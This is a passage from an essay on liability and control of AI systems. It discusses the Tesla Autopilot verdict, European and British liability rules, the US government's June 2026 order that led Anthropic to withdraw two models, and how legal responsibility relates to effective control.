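In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

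The division of fault fits the evidence reasonably well. McGee could have prevented this crash by looking up, and Tesla could have prevented a whole class of crashes by blocking Autopilot on such roads. But jurors weigh how badly each party behaved, not how much control it had, and another jury could easily have assigned 50 percent to each. The money also divides differently from the fault, because punitive damages mean Tesla owes far more than its third and McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

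The amount a maker owes also depends on where the crash happens. In Florida, Tesla had to pay only its own share of the $129 million in compensation, but punitive damages brought its total to $243 million. Under the new European directive, a maker whose defective product contributes to an injury owes the victims full compensation, even if a third party such as the driver also contributed. The maker can then try to recover some of it from the driver. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, so on the jury's figures Tesla would have owed the victims $129 million.

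The case also shows why disclosure matters. According to *The Washington Post*, Tesla said before the trial that it did not have some important data from the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and Tesla later acknowledged that a copy had been on its own servers. Few injured people could pay for an expert like that. A court applying the European directive could have ordered disclosure and presumed a defect if Tesla failed to comply, but it would first have had to learn that the data existed.

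### When a state withdraws an AI model

States usually control technology through rules made years ahead, but in June 2026 the US government acted much faster against two of Anthropic's general-purpose AI models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June, issued under the commerce secretary, that required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June after the company agreed to additional safeguards, and access returned on 1 July.

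The government clearly had the power to stop the models, but it has published so little that it is hard to tell whether it knew enough to use that power well. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a presidential order issued ten days before the letter had stated that it did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing". The Commerce Department used export controls instead. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model.

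The presidential order led to a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models. The government reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The open questions include which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether developers may share models with other governments.

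Britain's Act gives the state a similar power to withdraw a car's authorisation, but a company can read the conditions beforehand and design its cars to meet them. A developer that cannot read the conditions has to guess what the government wants. The secrecy may be partly justified if the framework describes dangerous capabilities, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials are responding to a real danger.

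### Paying for a system and controlling it

Laws can settle who must compensate a victim without finding anyone who was in control. Under a 2018 Act in Britain, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, its insurer pays the victims first, even though it had no control over the car, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. This works well for victims, who get their money without having to understand the technology, but it doesn't by itself ensure that defects such as a faulty camera are fixed.

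Duties to act are more closely connected with control, because a company that must test, warn, monitor and update its system will usually gain some control over it. But an employer can have an appointed overseer, complete instructions and six months of records, and still have nobody who would notice that its program rejects good applicants. The employer's control depends on what the overseer knows and does, which an inspector cannot learn from the paperwork alone.

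Santoni de Sio and colleagues observe that people can remain legally liable for a system they can no longer effectively control. They also argue that moral and legal responsibility often overlap but never fully coincide. The driver of the low-sun car, for example, could be guilty of careless driving in a country that requires constant supervision but immune in another that had authorised the same car to drive itself, even though the driver would have known as much about the camera and had the same two seconds to brake in both countries.
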